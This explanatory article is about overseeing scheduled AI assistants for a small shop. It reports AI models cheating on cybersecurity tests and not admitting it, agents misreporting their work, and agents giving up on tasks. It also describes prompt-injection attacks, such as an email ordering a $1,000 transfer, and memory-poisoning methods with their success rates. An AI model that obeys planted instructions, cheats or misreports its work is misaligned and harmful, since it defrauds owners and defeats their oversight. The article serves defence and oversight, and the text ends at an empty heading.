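Even a model that is stronger overall may be worse at a particular recurring job. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5.6 models did best on forecasting and detection, whereas Qwen3.7 Plus did best on routine tasks. A set-up that helps one model may also not help another. On news alerts, GPT models scored about five points higher when they ran on a schedule, or used a small program to watch for news, than when they chose their own sleep times. The method made no clear difference for Qwen. So the test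 after a change of model should use the whole set-up, however good the new model's general scores are.

According to Anthropic, every run of a Claude Code routine uses the model its owner selected. This protects the owner from an unannounced switch as long as Anthropic keeps that model available, but the tools can still change. Suppose an update makes the dashboard's connector return only the first 50 orders. The summaries stay correct until a day with more than 50 orders, perhaps in early December, and then they understate the shop's best days. The shortened list looks complete, whereas a renamed field would probably have caused an error, and the assistant could have adjusted its request.

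The owner could catch many of these changes by testing the assistant on a few past days. She could save the emails and sales records from an ordinary day, a public holiday and the busiest day of the year, along with a correct summary of each. After any change she knows about, she has the assistant summarize those days again and compares the new summaries with the correct ones. The busiest day would reveal the 50-order limit only if the assistant fetched the orders through the updated connector instead of reading them from a saved file.

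### Mistakes that later runs inherit

Suppose the owner also wants a running total for the month, and the assistant calculates it by adding each day's sales to the total in the previous summary. On February 3, the assistant misreads $460 as $640. The total will be $180 too high that day and in the remaining 17 weekday summaries that month, even if the assistant makes no further mistake. If the assistant added up the month's sales from the dashboard each time, the error would last one day.

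Starting a fresh session for each run limits the build-up of errors, because the assistant's mistakes don't carry over unless it reads its own earlier output. The owner's corrections are lost too. Agents with a memory, which stores information from one run for use in later ones, can carry errors much further, including false information from outsiders.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a simulated online shop for a year. The simulation used demand records for 98,843 real products. Twice a day, the agent could choose products, set prices and respond to shortages and refunds. The study tested eight models, each in two agent frameworks, with three runs per pairing.

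In a simulated shop, one agent using Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would concentrate customers on the rest, when in fact each product had its own demand. The idea stayed in the agent's memory, and the shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. An agent using Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the year as ending on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop on day 282. It discovered the mistake after day 285 had passed.

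The wrong date did less harm than the theory about weak products because the calendar soon showed that the date was wrong. The theory was harder to disprove. If sales from the smaller range look poor, an agent can blame the season or the remaining products. The shop's owner should therefore worry most about stored conclusions that no later figure will clearly disprove, such as "customers don't mind a late reply".

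Some agents did less as the year went on. One that used Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, although it still had things to try. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. Even in their least active 30 days, three human participants acted in every period, while the agents' averages ranged from 11% to 99% of periods.

The human participants, who had no experience of online selling, finished with an average of about 218,000 yuan. The best pairing of model and framework averaged about 59,000, or 27% of that. This gap reflects business judgement as well as accumulated errors, so it isn't a fair guide to simpler tasks such as a morning summary. A simple program that followed fixed rules is a more informative comparison. It finished with about 24,000 yuan, more than six of the 16 pairings did. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar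 result. Four of the five agents it tested did worse than a rule-based program at managing 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days.

A fixed rule should do any part of a recurring job that it can. A spreadsheet can add up the month's sales the same way every morning, and the assistant can then explain the total. Jin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, did poorly on price checks when it had to handle each one itself, but got all of them right when it wrote a program to check the prices and send the notices.

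More frequent runs can also make a judgement worse. In the forecasting task, agents on a schedule ran most often, and they repeatedly moved their predictions closer to a definite yes or no. They ended up with many confident but wrong forecasts. An owner who asks every hour whether a supplier is in trouble might get a more alarming answer by evening without any new evidence.

### When people stop looking at the original data

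In October the shop's staff still compare the morning summary with the dashboard. By March nobody opens the dashboard, because the summary is quicker and has usually been right. Siegler similarly stopped checking his own inbox.

The staff then lose their sense of what the figures should look like. When the assistant began subtracting refunds twice in January, someone who used the dashboard daily might have noticed that $840 was too low. Someone who reads only the summaries can compare this week with last week, but from the second week onward both figures contain the same error, so the comparison is falsely reassuring.

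People seem to recognize failures more easily once they have experienced them. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, participants who had been through a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than those who only thought it could happen. These ratings are impressions and don't measure who catches more errors. Still, an owner whose assistant has worked well for a long time has had little practice spotting its mistakes.

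The shop needs at least one person who uses the original records for some other purpose. If the bookkeeper closes each month's books using the payment provider's statements, a total built from the summaries will not match the books by the end of January. That protection disappears if the bookkeeper starts copying figures from the summaries to save time.

### What better models fix

Better models already make fewer careless mistakes. They check before they retry, as the fall from 18% to 0.5% in Li's tests shows. Frontier models have also improved significantly on the consistency test in the past six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

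The Reddit posts show a similar trend. Failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% of all reported failures to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period, the share that involved stopping too early, wasting resources or running on without progress rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Because these are shares of all reports, one can fall just because another rises. But Mittal and colleagues plausibly suggest that the shift occurred because people give agents longer and more complicated jobs as the models improve. The shop's owner might likewise add refunds to the assistant's duties because it has become more reliable.

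Some improvements come from the software around the model. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 monitoring tasks in imitation email, calendar, finance and other apps, such as watching for a certain job advertisement and applying for it. The agents completed between 46% and 75% of the tasks, which lasted up to ten minutes. When the researchers extended the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% if it had to sleep and check again, and 69%, at about a tenth of the cost, if a tool woke it when the page changed. Newer models would probably score higher, but a 40-minute test can't show how an agent behaves after running for a week.

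A better model can't stop a service from acting on both a delayed request and its retry. To prevent that, the service has to accept a key that identifies them as the same request, and something has to attach the key to both. A better model also can't correct an outdated instruction if nothing it reads shows that the facts have changed. It might notice that emails to Priya bounce, but it can't discover that nobody opens her mailbox. In the refunds example, a model could point out the conflict if it read the dashboard's new definition, but if it received only the daily figures, it would subtract the $80 every time, as the owner had told it to.

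## Outside content and memory carried from run to run

The shop's email address is on its website, so anyone can write to it, and at 8:00 the assistant reads whatever has arrived. Some of those messages may come from people who want to influence what it does. The owner would delete a clumsy fraud if she opened the inbox herself, but the assistant may leave it out of the summary, and she may never find out that it came. A sender who fails on Monday can also try again on Tuesday.

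### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when an assistant wrongly treats text in an email, web page or file as an instruction. The model receives the task owner's instruction and this outside content together, as text, and has to work out which parts to obey. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to summarize their emails, and one email contains an instruction to transfer $1,000 to an account. If the attack works, Claude follows that instruction instead of the user's.

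According to Anthropic, such an attack requires Claude to be able both to read content from outside the sources the user trusts and to take actions that could harm the user. Removing either ability makes an attack more difficult. The shop's 8:00 task has both, because it reads strangers' emails and sends replies. If it could only leave drafts, an attacker would have much less to gain.

Anthropic trains Claude to recognize these attacks and scans outside content for them, but warns that the risk isn't zero. Running a task on Anthropic's servers protects the owner's computer from the code Claude runs, but Claude can still read and act through every account she has connected.

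The two conditions are a good test of a single run, but they don't cover every risk. An email can mislead without giving any instruction. If it falsely claims that the shop's courier is about to close, and the assistant repeats this in the summary, the owner may switch couriers herself. Checking whether both conditions hold at the same time is also less reassuring when the assistant has memory, because it could save a stranger's claim on Monday, in a run that has no power to act, and rely on it on Thursday in a run that does.

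### How a claim loses its source

Session context is what a model can read during one session, and long-term memory is what the assistant stores for later ones. In the OpenClaw version that Zhang and colleagues studied, long-term memory was a set of text files, including one for lasting knowledge and others for daily notes. The agent wrote to them when the user asked or when it decided to. When a session grew too long, OpenClaw replaced the older part with a summary, and under some settings a model first chose what to save.

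In the shop, a claim could move from one to the other like this:

1. On Monday morning, a background check reads an email that recommends a parcel insurer. It isn't urgent, so the owner gets no notification.
2. The check runs in the same conversation that the owner uses, so the email becomes part of the session context without her knowledge.
3. That afternoon, she asks the assistant to save what it has learned today. It writes the recommendation in its memory file as a plain fact and leaves out the sender.
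4. On Thursday, in a new session, she asks which insurer to use. The assistant finds the note and recommends the company.

If the assistant had searched the web on Thursday, it would probably have given her a link, and she could have judged the source. Instead, the advice appears to be the assistant's own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering".

Agents also lose track of how reliable a note is even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that 86% to 100% of stored proposals the user had never accepted appeared as confirmed information.

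### The HEARTBEAT study

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the whole path from exposure to memory to behaviour. They used OpenClaw as it stood on January 24, 2026, with its heartbeat running in the user's main session. To avoid misleading real agents, they built MissClaw, an isolated replica of Moltbook, a social network whose members are mostly AI agents. The false posts on it contained ordinary misinformation and no instructions to the agents.

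The nine test cases covered three domains:

- In software security, a post recommended a version of a real software package that had a known security problem.
- In finance, a post recommended the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services.
- In academic references, a discussion cited a paper that doesn't exist.

Five agents with different personalities, from "Bold" to "Skeptical", took part, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. An agent counted as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or if it cited the invented paper. The same model judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample.

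The first experiment measured influence within the same session. The highest error rate, 61%, came from the Bold agent when a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it. In the same conditions, the Skeptical agent was wrong 17% of the time, and the five agents averaged about 47%. Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the author's status. Emails usually arrive without approving comments, so these rates don't transfer directly to the shop's inbox.

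Web search didn't reliably help. The Bold agent's rate was 61% with or without search, and in the finance cases it rose from 67% to 92% with search. Search could hardly have settled those cases because the services were invented, and the agents could also choose not to search.

The second experiment tested long-term memory. The researchers directed each agent to a single false post, with a moderator as author and unanimous comments. They then gave it ordinary tasks, asked it to save its memories, and put a related question to it in a new session. The third experiment repeated this with a more realistic feed in which one post in 20 was false. These are the results without web search:

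| What the user asked the agent to save | Single post: saved | Single post: misled later | One in 20: saved | One in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting, as a casual aside | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Useful findings from the whole session, in its memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

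The often-quoted 91% and 76% therefore come from a single false post, combined with the strongest social cues and the most explicit request to save. With web search, the 76% fell to 42%. Among 19 harmless posts, even the most explicit request led to later influence in only 18% of cases, or 11% with search.

The row of zeros is encouraging because these agents didn't save the false claims unasked. But people do ask assistants to remember things, and some agents save more readily than OpenClaw did. Small rates also add up over repeated runs. Suppose the owner casually asks her assistant to note anything interesting on each of 20 days, each day's feed contains a different false post, and she later asks about every subject. At 4.4% each time, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 59%. This estimate is rough because the 4.4% comes from two runs out of 45.

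### What the software fix changed

A code change proposed in February 2026, *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, removes a heartbeat from the session's transcript if it ended with nothing to report. Its stated purpose was to stop empty exchanges from filling the context, but it also helps with security. In the shop, Monday's email would disappear from the session with the rest of the check, so the owner's afternoon request could no longer save it.

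The fix doesn't help if one email in a batch leads to an alert, because that run then stays in the conversation, along with everything else it read. It also doesn't remove notes the agent has already written to its memory file. OpenClaw's later documentation describes another route, in which a heartbeat could silently record a finding for the agent to use when the owner next wrote. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their experiments after the fix, so their figures don't measure its effect.

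On March 14, OpenClaw added an option to start a fresh session for each heartbeat, but heartbeats still share the main conversation by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Sharing the conversation suits an agent that only checks its owner's to-do list, but a fresh session would be a safer default for one that reads strangers' emails.

### Why a fresh session isn't enough

A fresh session removes the old conversation but not what the assistant has stored. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, tested this with five models on a system similar to OpenClaw. They planted hostile content in one session, discarded the conversation but kept the stored files and memories, then made an ordinary request in a new session. The attack succeeded in 74% of cases when it aimed to plant a false fact, 36% when it aimed to change the agent's actions, and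 7% when it aimed to change a preference. Of the three, a false fact is the one a morning summary is most likely to pass on.

The affected work can look normal. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that completes an expense summary correctly except that it names the wrong company to pay. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with two older models, removing the hostile content before the new session. Where the agent had saved a planted rule, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of cases, it made the attacker's choice, finished the task properly and showed no odd behaviour along the way. The owner would have to check the payee to notice the error, because the rest of the summary would be correct.

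These rates exclude cases where the agent saved nothing, and the test encouraged saving by asking the agent to adopt a working convention. A smaller test with Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, counted every case. The agent made the attacker's choice 42.5% of the time after reading a web page with planted text, compared with 2.5% after a clean page.

The design of the memory system also affects how often hostile text influences later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, placing one hostile text in an early session. The text influenced at least one later task in 15% of runs with the most resistant system and 46% with the least resistant. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the text affected later tasks less often in all five systems, and not at all in one. A newly installed assistant may therefore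 be more vulnerable than one with a long history.

A separate session protects the owner's conversation only if the background run also can't write to the memory that her conversation uses. She could let the run read that memory but not change it. The run then couldn't save anything for next time, and it still wouldn't have the day's conversation. OpenClaw offers a partial compromise by running a job apart from the conversation but with some context from it. But it takes that context when the owner creates the job, so this morning's news would still be missing.

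### Screening and source labels

Software can screen each memory before saving it, but screening catches instructions much better than false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested his own company's memory product. Its screening caught 83% of prompt injections in a standard test. He then added 360 plainly worded false memories, which made up 1.2% of the total, and the screening rejected none of them. The assistant's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. A better filter would probably not have helped, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

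Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that checking memory entries as they were saved stopped many that were harmful by themselves, but was much less reliable when the harm depended on other entries or on a later situation.

A source label can help by telling the assistant how far to trust a memory. Karunanidhi's product gives each memory a score when it looks for material to answer a question. In simplified form, the score is:

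*w*ₛ × *similarity* + *w*ₜ × *trust*

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content, and the two weights set how much each counts. An outside memory therefore ranks above one of the user's own if its lead in similarity is greater than:

0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

With the product's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the threshold was 0.175. The false memories had a lead of 0.32, well above the threshold, so the label made almost no difference, and accuracy was 32%. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raised the threshold to 0.54 and accuracy to 48%.

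In a test with no attack, where the correct answers came from outside sources, the stronger label reduced accuracy from 86% to 4% because the assistant no longer retrieved them. That would be disastrous for the shop, which learns most of what it needs from customers' emails. Karunanidhi's results are credible partly because they reflect badly on his own product. He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from outside, so that outside content is still retrieved but can't crowd out the rest, though he hasn't built this yet.

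The label showing where content came from must also stay with it when an agent rewrites it. If an agent summarizes a stranger's email and the software labels the summary as the agent's own work, the system gives the stranger's claims more trust than they warrant. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes permanently recording each memory's origin when the agent first saves it, so that summarizing the memory can't give it more authority. In tests with eight leading models, attacks that disguised a memory's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against the new design, which did not interfere with legitimate work.

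This is the most promising result among these defences, although it comes from the designers' own benchmark. The design controls what a memory can authorize, so it could stop a stranger's email from authorizing a refund, but it can't establish whether the customer's jumper arrived torn.

### Approving and expiring memories

The owner could also approve each change to the assistant's memory. *memorywire* (2026) describes a system that compares a proposed note with what the memory already contains, shows her the difference, and saves the note only if she agrees. It handles deletions and merges the same way. On Monday, this would have given her a chance to stop the insurer's recommendation, but only if the request showed that it came from a stranger's email, because "Save: preferred parcel insurer" looks harmless by itself.

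Here too, people who are asked to approve many similar requests stop reading them. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) points out that questions burden the user, while verifying a claim independently can reveal sensitive queries to outside services. For example, an assistant that looked up every customer's complaint online to protect the shop could expose customers' private information.

A sensible compromise is for the assistant to ask only about notes that would change what it does, such as a new supplier, payment detail or permission. Permissions also need a stated scope, because *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that agents tend to apply a note about a harmless task to a serious one. For example, "don't ask before deleting old to-do lists" is much safer than "don't ask before deleting".

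Saving less would reduce all of this work, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that eagerly saving and recalling information helps agents with long tasks, while also giving attackers more opportunities.

An expiry date limits how long a bad note can do harm. Waiting for the note's influence to fade is a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues gave agents four unrelated sessions between the hostile content and the test. Among agents that had saved the rule, the share that followed it fell only from 70% to 60% with one model, and from 62.5% to 50% with another.

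Expiry dates must also apply to copies of a saved note. In tests by Yang and colleagues, copies from later sessions were involved in 18% to 40% of the cases where planted content resurfaced, depending on the memory system. If Monday's note expires after 30 days but Thursday's summary repeats it with a new date, the claim stays in memory after the note expires. A copy should therefore keep the original's date and source.

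Expiry also deletes useful notes, including the owner's corrections. She could set notes from outside content to expire after a month and keep her own until she changes them. A correct note about a customer's wool allergy might still be deleted, so the assistant should list expiring notes before it deletes them.

### Keeping reading apart from acting

The owner can also divide the job so that no single part both reads strangers' emails and acts on them. In the shop, one model could read each email and fill in a short form with an order number and a type of request from a fixed list, such as "exchange" or "damaged item". Ordinary software would check the form, and a second model would prepare the reply from the form and the shop's own records. An instruction hidden in the email would not reach the second model, because the form has no field for free text.

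The form must stay narrow for this to work. If it included a box for "other comments", the stranger's text would reach the second model. The reading model also shouldn't write to the memory that the second model uses, or the claim could reach that model in a later run. A narrow form makes the system less flexible. An email asking whether a jumper would suit a grandmother with a bad shoulder fits none of the types, so it has to wait for a person.

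Karunanidhi discusses CaMeL, a research system that applies a similar principle by preventing outside data from changing the program that decides what the agent does. He points out that such systems restrict what the data can cause but don't stop the agent from treating false data as true. A dishonest customer could still get "damaged item, order 212" onto the form, and the software would confirm only that order 212 exists, so somebody should ask for a photograph of the jumper before the shop pays a refund.

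## Reviewing runs afterwards: records, samples and alerts

A customer writes that the shop promised her a full refund three weeks ago. The owner doesn't remember the promise because the assistant answered the customer's earlier email. To find out what happened, the owner needs the run record, the stored account of what the assistant read, did and produced during a run. Ideally, somebody would have read the record before the customer complained, because complaints are a slow and expensive way to find faults.

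### What a run record needs to hold

A reviewer who wasn't there can reconstruct a run from seven items:

| Item | In the Tuesday run | What the reviewer can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Schedule, 8:00; started at 8:03 | Tell an ordinary run from a late one |
| Instruction version | Wording saved on October 14 | Judge the run by the instruction it had, not today's |
| Model version | The model's full name | See whether the trouble began with a new model |
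| Sources read | 23 emails; dashboard totals as received | Tell a wrong source from a wrong reading of it |
| Actions taken | One post and six replies, with text and recipients | Check the assistant's description of its work |
| Permission used | "Send email", granted in October | Know which permission to narrow or withdraw |
| Result | Summary posted; five replies sent, one failed | Tell a finished run from a successful one |

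The sources are the easiest item to lose. A link to the dashboard isn't enough, because by March it may show different figures for that Tuesday. In January, when the assistant began subtracting refunds twice, a good record would have held the $920 it received, the instruction to subtract refunds and the $840 it reported. The $840 alone would have looked like a slow day, but a reviewer who saw all three together could have found the cause in a minute.

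A complete record is also another copy of customers' private messages. The shop can reduce this problem by storing references to the original emails, which stay in the mailbox, and copying only the figures that might change.

An assistant's own account of what it did is weak evidence, even when the owner asks for it directly. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. When the testers asked about it, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. An assistant handling a shop's inbox has less reason to cheat than one taking a cybersecurity test, but the Reddit posts collected by Mittal and colleagues show that agents misreport ordinary work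 too. The model's visible reasoning is also an incomplete record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

### What the products keep

Claude Code routines give an individual user a fairly full record. The routine's page lists its past runs, and each opens as a session where the user can see what Claude did and continue the conversation. Users need to open a run to check its work, because the green status in the list shows only that the session ended normally. Anthropic describes no history of earlier prompts on that page, so users who edit the prompt should keep dated copies. Users can also delete a run's session, so the list is useful for their own review but is poor evidence in a dispute. Records in outside services don't solve this problem, because a routine's code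 changes and Slack messages carry the user's name.

Claude Cowork also lists past runs on its "Scheduled" page. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can stream Cowork events to their own monitoring software through OpenTelemetry, a common format for activity data. Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a company retrieve records of its staff's use, also covers Cowork use on the web and on phones.

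ChatGPT shows task results on a "Scheduled" page, and OpenAI includes scheduled tasks in its Compliance API for Enterprise customers. The API leaves out shared task links and the copies of instructions saved in them, so a company that relies on it could miss how a faulty task spread among its staff. Exports of personal account data don't include scheduled tasks, so anyone on a personal plan who wants to keep a task's history has to save it themselves.

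She can keep a simple record without these business features. In the saved instruction, she could ask the assistant to add a row to a spreadsheet at each run, with the time, the date of the instruction, the number of emails read, the dashboard total as received and the recipients of any replies. The assistant writes this row itself, so the owner should sometimes compare it with the mailbox's "Sent" folder, which the mail service keeps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise recommend that companies compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions.

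### How long a fault lasts when somebody reads a sample

Few owners will read every record, so most will review only a sample. The detection delay is the number of runs between the start of a fault and its discovery. Suppose a fault affects every run until somebody finds it. If the owner reviews a random share *q* of runs and spots the fault in each run she reviews with probability *d*, then she has a probability *qd* of finding it in any given run.

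Call the mean delay *E*, counting the run in which she finds the fault. One run always passes, and with probability 1 − *qd* the fault survives it and she is back where she started:

*E* = 1 + (1 − *qd*) × *E*, which gives *E* = 1/(*qd*)

If a reviewer checks one run in five and spots a recurring fault in 60% of the runs she checks, the mean delay before she finds it is 1/(0.2 × 0.6), or about eight runs. For a task that runs every weekday, that is more than a week and a half.

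| Runs reviewed | Chance of spotting the fault | Mean delay in runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 1.7 |
| All | 10% | 10 |
| One in five | 90% | 5.6 |
| One in five | 60% | 8.3 |
| One in twenty | 60% | 33 |

An owner who carefully reads one run in five therefore finds faults sooner than one who skims every run and notices a fault only a tenth of the time. But the eight-run delay is an average, and actual delays vary widely. With the one-in-five sample, a fault has about an 8% chance of going unnoticed for 20 runs, or four working weeks.

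The formula also assumes that each review is an independent chance to spot the fault, which is too optimistic for many faults. Suppose 60% of faults are obvious in a summary and the other 40% look fine in every summary. The owner finds the obvious ones after about five runs but never finds the rest from summaries. In some reviews, she therefore has to check the dashboard and the inbox directly.

How she picks the runs also matters. If she reviews every Friday, the mean delay for a fault that affects all runs falls from 8.3 runs to 6.3, because she never goes more than a week without looking. But she will never see a fault that appears only on Mondays, when the assistant has to cover the weekend's orders. Picking one random day each week gives a mean delay of about 6.6 runs and can catch the Monday fault too. I would call that the sensible default if these reviews were her only defence.

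A series of clean reviews is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, and 20 clean runs with a rate as high as about 14%, or one bad run in seven. These figures assume that the reviewer notices every bad run. If she notices only 60% of them, 20 clean reviews are consistent with a failure rate as high as 23%.

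### What to sample and what to review in full

Sampling works for the morning summary because the harm builds up slowly and the shop can correct it. If a wrong summary costs the shop $10 a day in poor decisions, a lasting fault costs about $83 before the owner finds it when she reviews one run in five, and $17 when she reviews them all. Reviewing the other 200 or so runs each year would take her about 27 hours, at eight minutes each, and would save $67 per lasting fault. If a wrong summary cost $500 a day, the saving would be more than $3,300 per fault, and she should review every run.

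Refunds are different because a wrong one does all its damage at once. Suppose the assistant proposes two refunds every weekday, about 500 a year, and one in a hundred is wrong. An owner who reviews a fifth of them afterwards, and spots 60% of the errors she sees, will find about 0.6 of the five wrong refunds, after the money has gone. If she reviews them all before payment, she stops three. At a minute each, this takes her two minutes a day.

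So she should review every irreversible action and sample the routine ones. The review should come before the action if the product can hold it for approval. If it can't, a review the same day is still worthwhile, since she may be able to phone a customer before they rely on a wrong promise. The sample should favour runs that are more likely to be wrong, such as the first few after a change of model or instruction, but it should also include a few ordinary runs so that she can find problems she doesn't expect.

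### Alerts and checks against the original data

Alerts can shorten the delay between reviews. They should come from something other than the assistant, such as a spreadsheet formula, a mail rule or a company's monitoring software, because a fault in the assistant could also stop it from raising the alarm. Four would suit the shop:

- A missing run. If no summary has reached the team channel by 8:15, the owner gets a text message.
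- Unusual volume. The assistant normally sends about 20 replies a day. If customers write independently of one another, a day with more than 33 should come up by chance less than once a year, so 34 deserves a look.
- A new recipient. The shop gets new customers all the time, so an alert for every unfamiliar address would be useless. A reply that goes to any address other than the one that wrote in is much more suspicious.
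- Changed output. The summary has lost its order count, is half its usual length or reports a total far outside the normal range.

None of these would catch the $840, because it is a believable total in a summary of the usual length. A weekly check against the original data would catch it. A spreadsheet can compare the totals in the summaries with the payment provider's statement and flag any day on which they differ by more than a few dollars. This is the most useful automatic check for a job that reports figures. There is no equivalent automatic check for replies to customers, because somebody has to read the original email to know whether the answer was right.

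Every alert also takes some of the owner's attention. Suppose an assistant does 250 runs a year, and an alert fires on 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones. If 2% of runs are bad, the owner gets four or five real alerts a year and about 12 false ones, so roughly one in four is real. If the assistant improves until one run in 500 is bad, the owner gets about one real alert every two years and still gets 12 or 13 false ones a year. As the assistant improves, a larger share of the alerts are false, and ignoring them feels more reasonable.

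Poor warnings waste people's time and make them less accurate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research finding that people may do worse with an automated aid than without it when the aid is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time. The shop's alert is well above that threshold, classifying about 95% of runs correctly, yet three in four of its alarms are false. An owner should therefore judge an alert by the share of its alarms that are real. Only alarms that need action the same day should go to her phone. Others, such as one for a summary slightly shorter than usual, can wait for the weekly review.

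### People watching reliable machines

The chance that a reviewer spots a fault, *d*, depends on the person, and researchers were studying it long before AI assistants existed. In a flight simulation run by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*), 24 adults steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

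Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between the two rates. Participants whose software alternated soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose software was constant caught far fewer, and whether its rate was high or low made no significant difference. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working altogether. The participants who had used the constant software then improved but never caught up with the others.

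The participants seem to have formed an early opinion of the software and stopped checking it. People can easily fall into the same habit with an assistant that has produced a decent summary every morning since October.

But Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a single failure in a 30-minute session. Participants who also had to steer and manage fuel were more likely to catch the failure if it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, while those who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods. At the shop, ten uninterrupted minutes of review should catch more problems than half an hour of glancing at summaries between customers.

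These participants watched events live, and even the rarest failure occurred within half an hour. The owner, by contrast, reads records afterwards and may see only five bad runs in a year, which creates a second difficulty.

### Looking for something rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Radiologists and airport security officers have the same problem despite their training, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

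Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people mostly keep their ability to tell a target from other things. But after a long run without targets, they need more evidence before they report one, and they decide more quickly that nothing is there. Attention also plays a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

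It isn't clear how much of this applies to reading summaries. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right, but the shop's owner rarely learns that. The loss also depends on the kind of fault. If she reviews one run in five, a fall in *d* from 93% to 70%, as in Wolfe's experiment, would raise the mean delay for a lasting fault only from about 5.4 to 7.1 runs, because she can still catch it at a later review. She has only one chance to catch a single wrong refund.

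### A test with coding agents

The closest recent test with AI agents gives lower figures. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a built-in check, with a comment that explained the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

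Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. At that rate, an owner who reviews one run in five would need about 13 runs to find a fault that persists across runs. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, participants rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five.

Participants' confidence was therefore nearly useless for predicting whether they had fixed the silent defect, but the time they spent was a good predictor. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone on the repair itself. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, whereas experience with AI agents made no difference. For the shop, this suggests that the best reviewer is somebody who knows the accounts, even if they have never used the assistant.

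Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. They did do better in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, fixing 51% of the silent defects compared with 28% in the first half.

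Unlike the flight experiments, this study didn't vary the agent's reliability. A third of its tasks contained a silent defect, far more than in a scheduled task that works well, so a reviewer who has seen months of good summaries might do worse than the participants. But the shop's owner might do better because she knows her business, while the participants were new to the code.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for signs that a reviewer has stopped reviewing, such as falling review times with an unchanged approval rate. The owner could time each review. If the time drops from eight minutes to one and she still finds nothing wrong, she has probably stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's output, and that people regularly do the job without AI. Once a month, the owner might total the previous day's orders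 herself before she opens the summary. In a larger company, such measurements amount to workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Staff who know that a manager is timing them can also leave a page open to make a review look longer.

### Planted test cases

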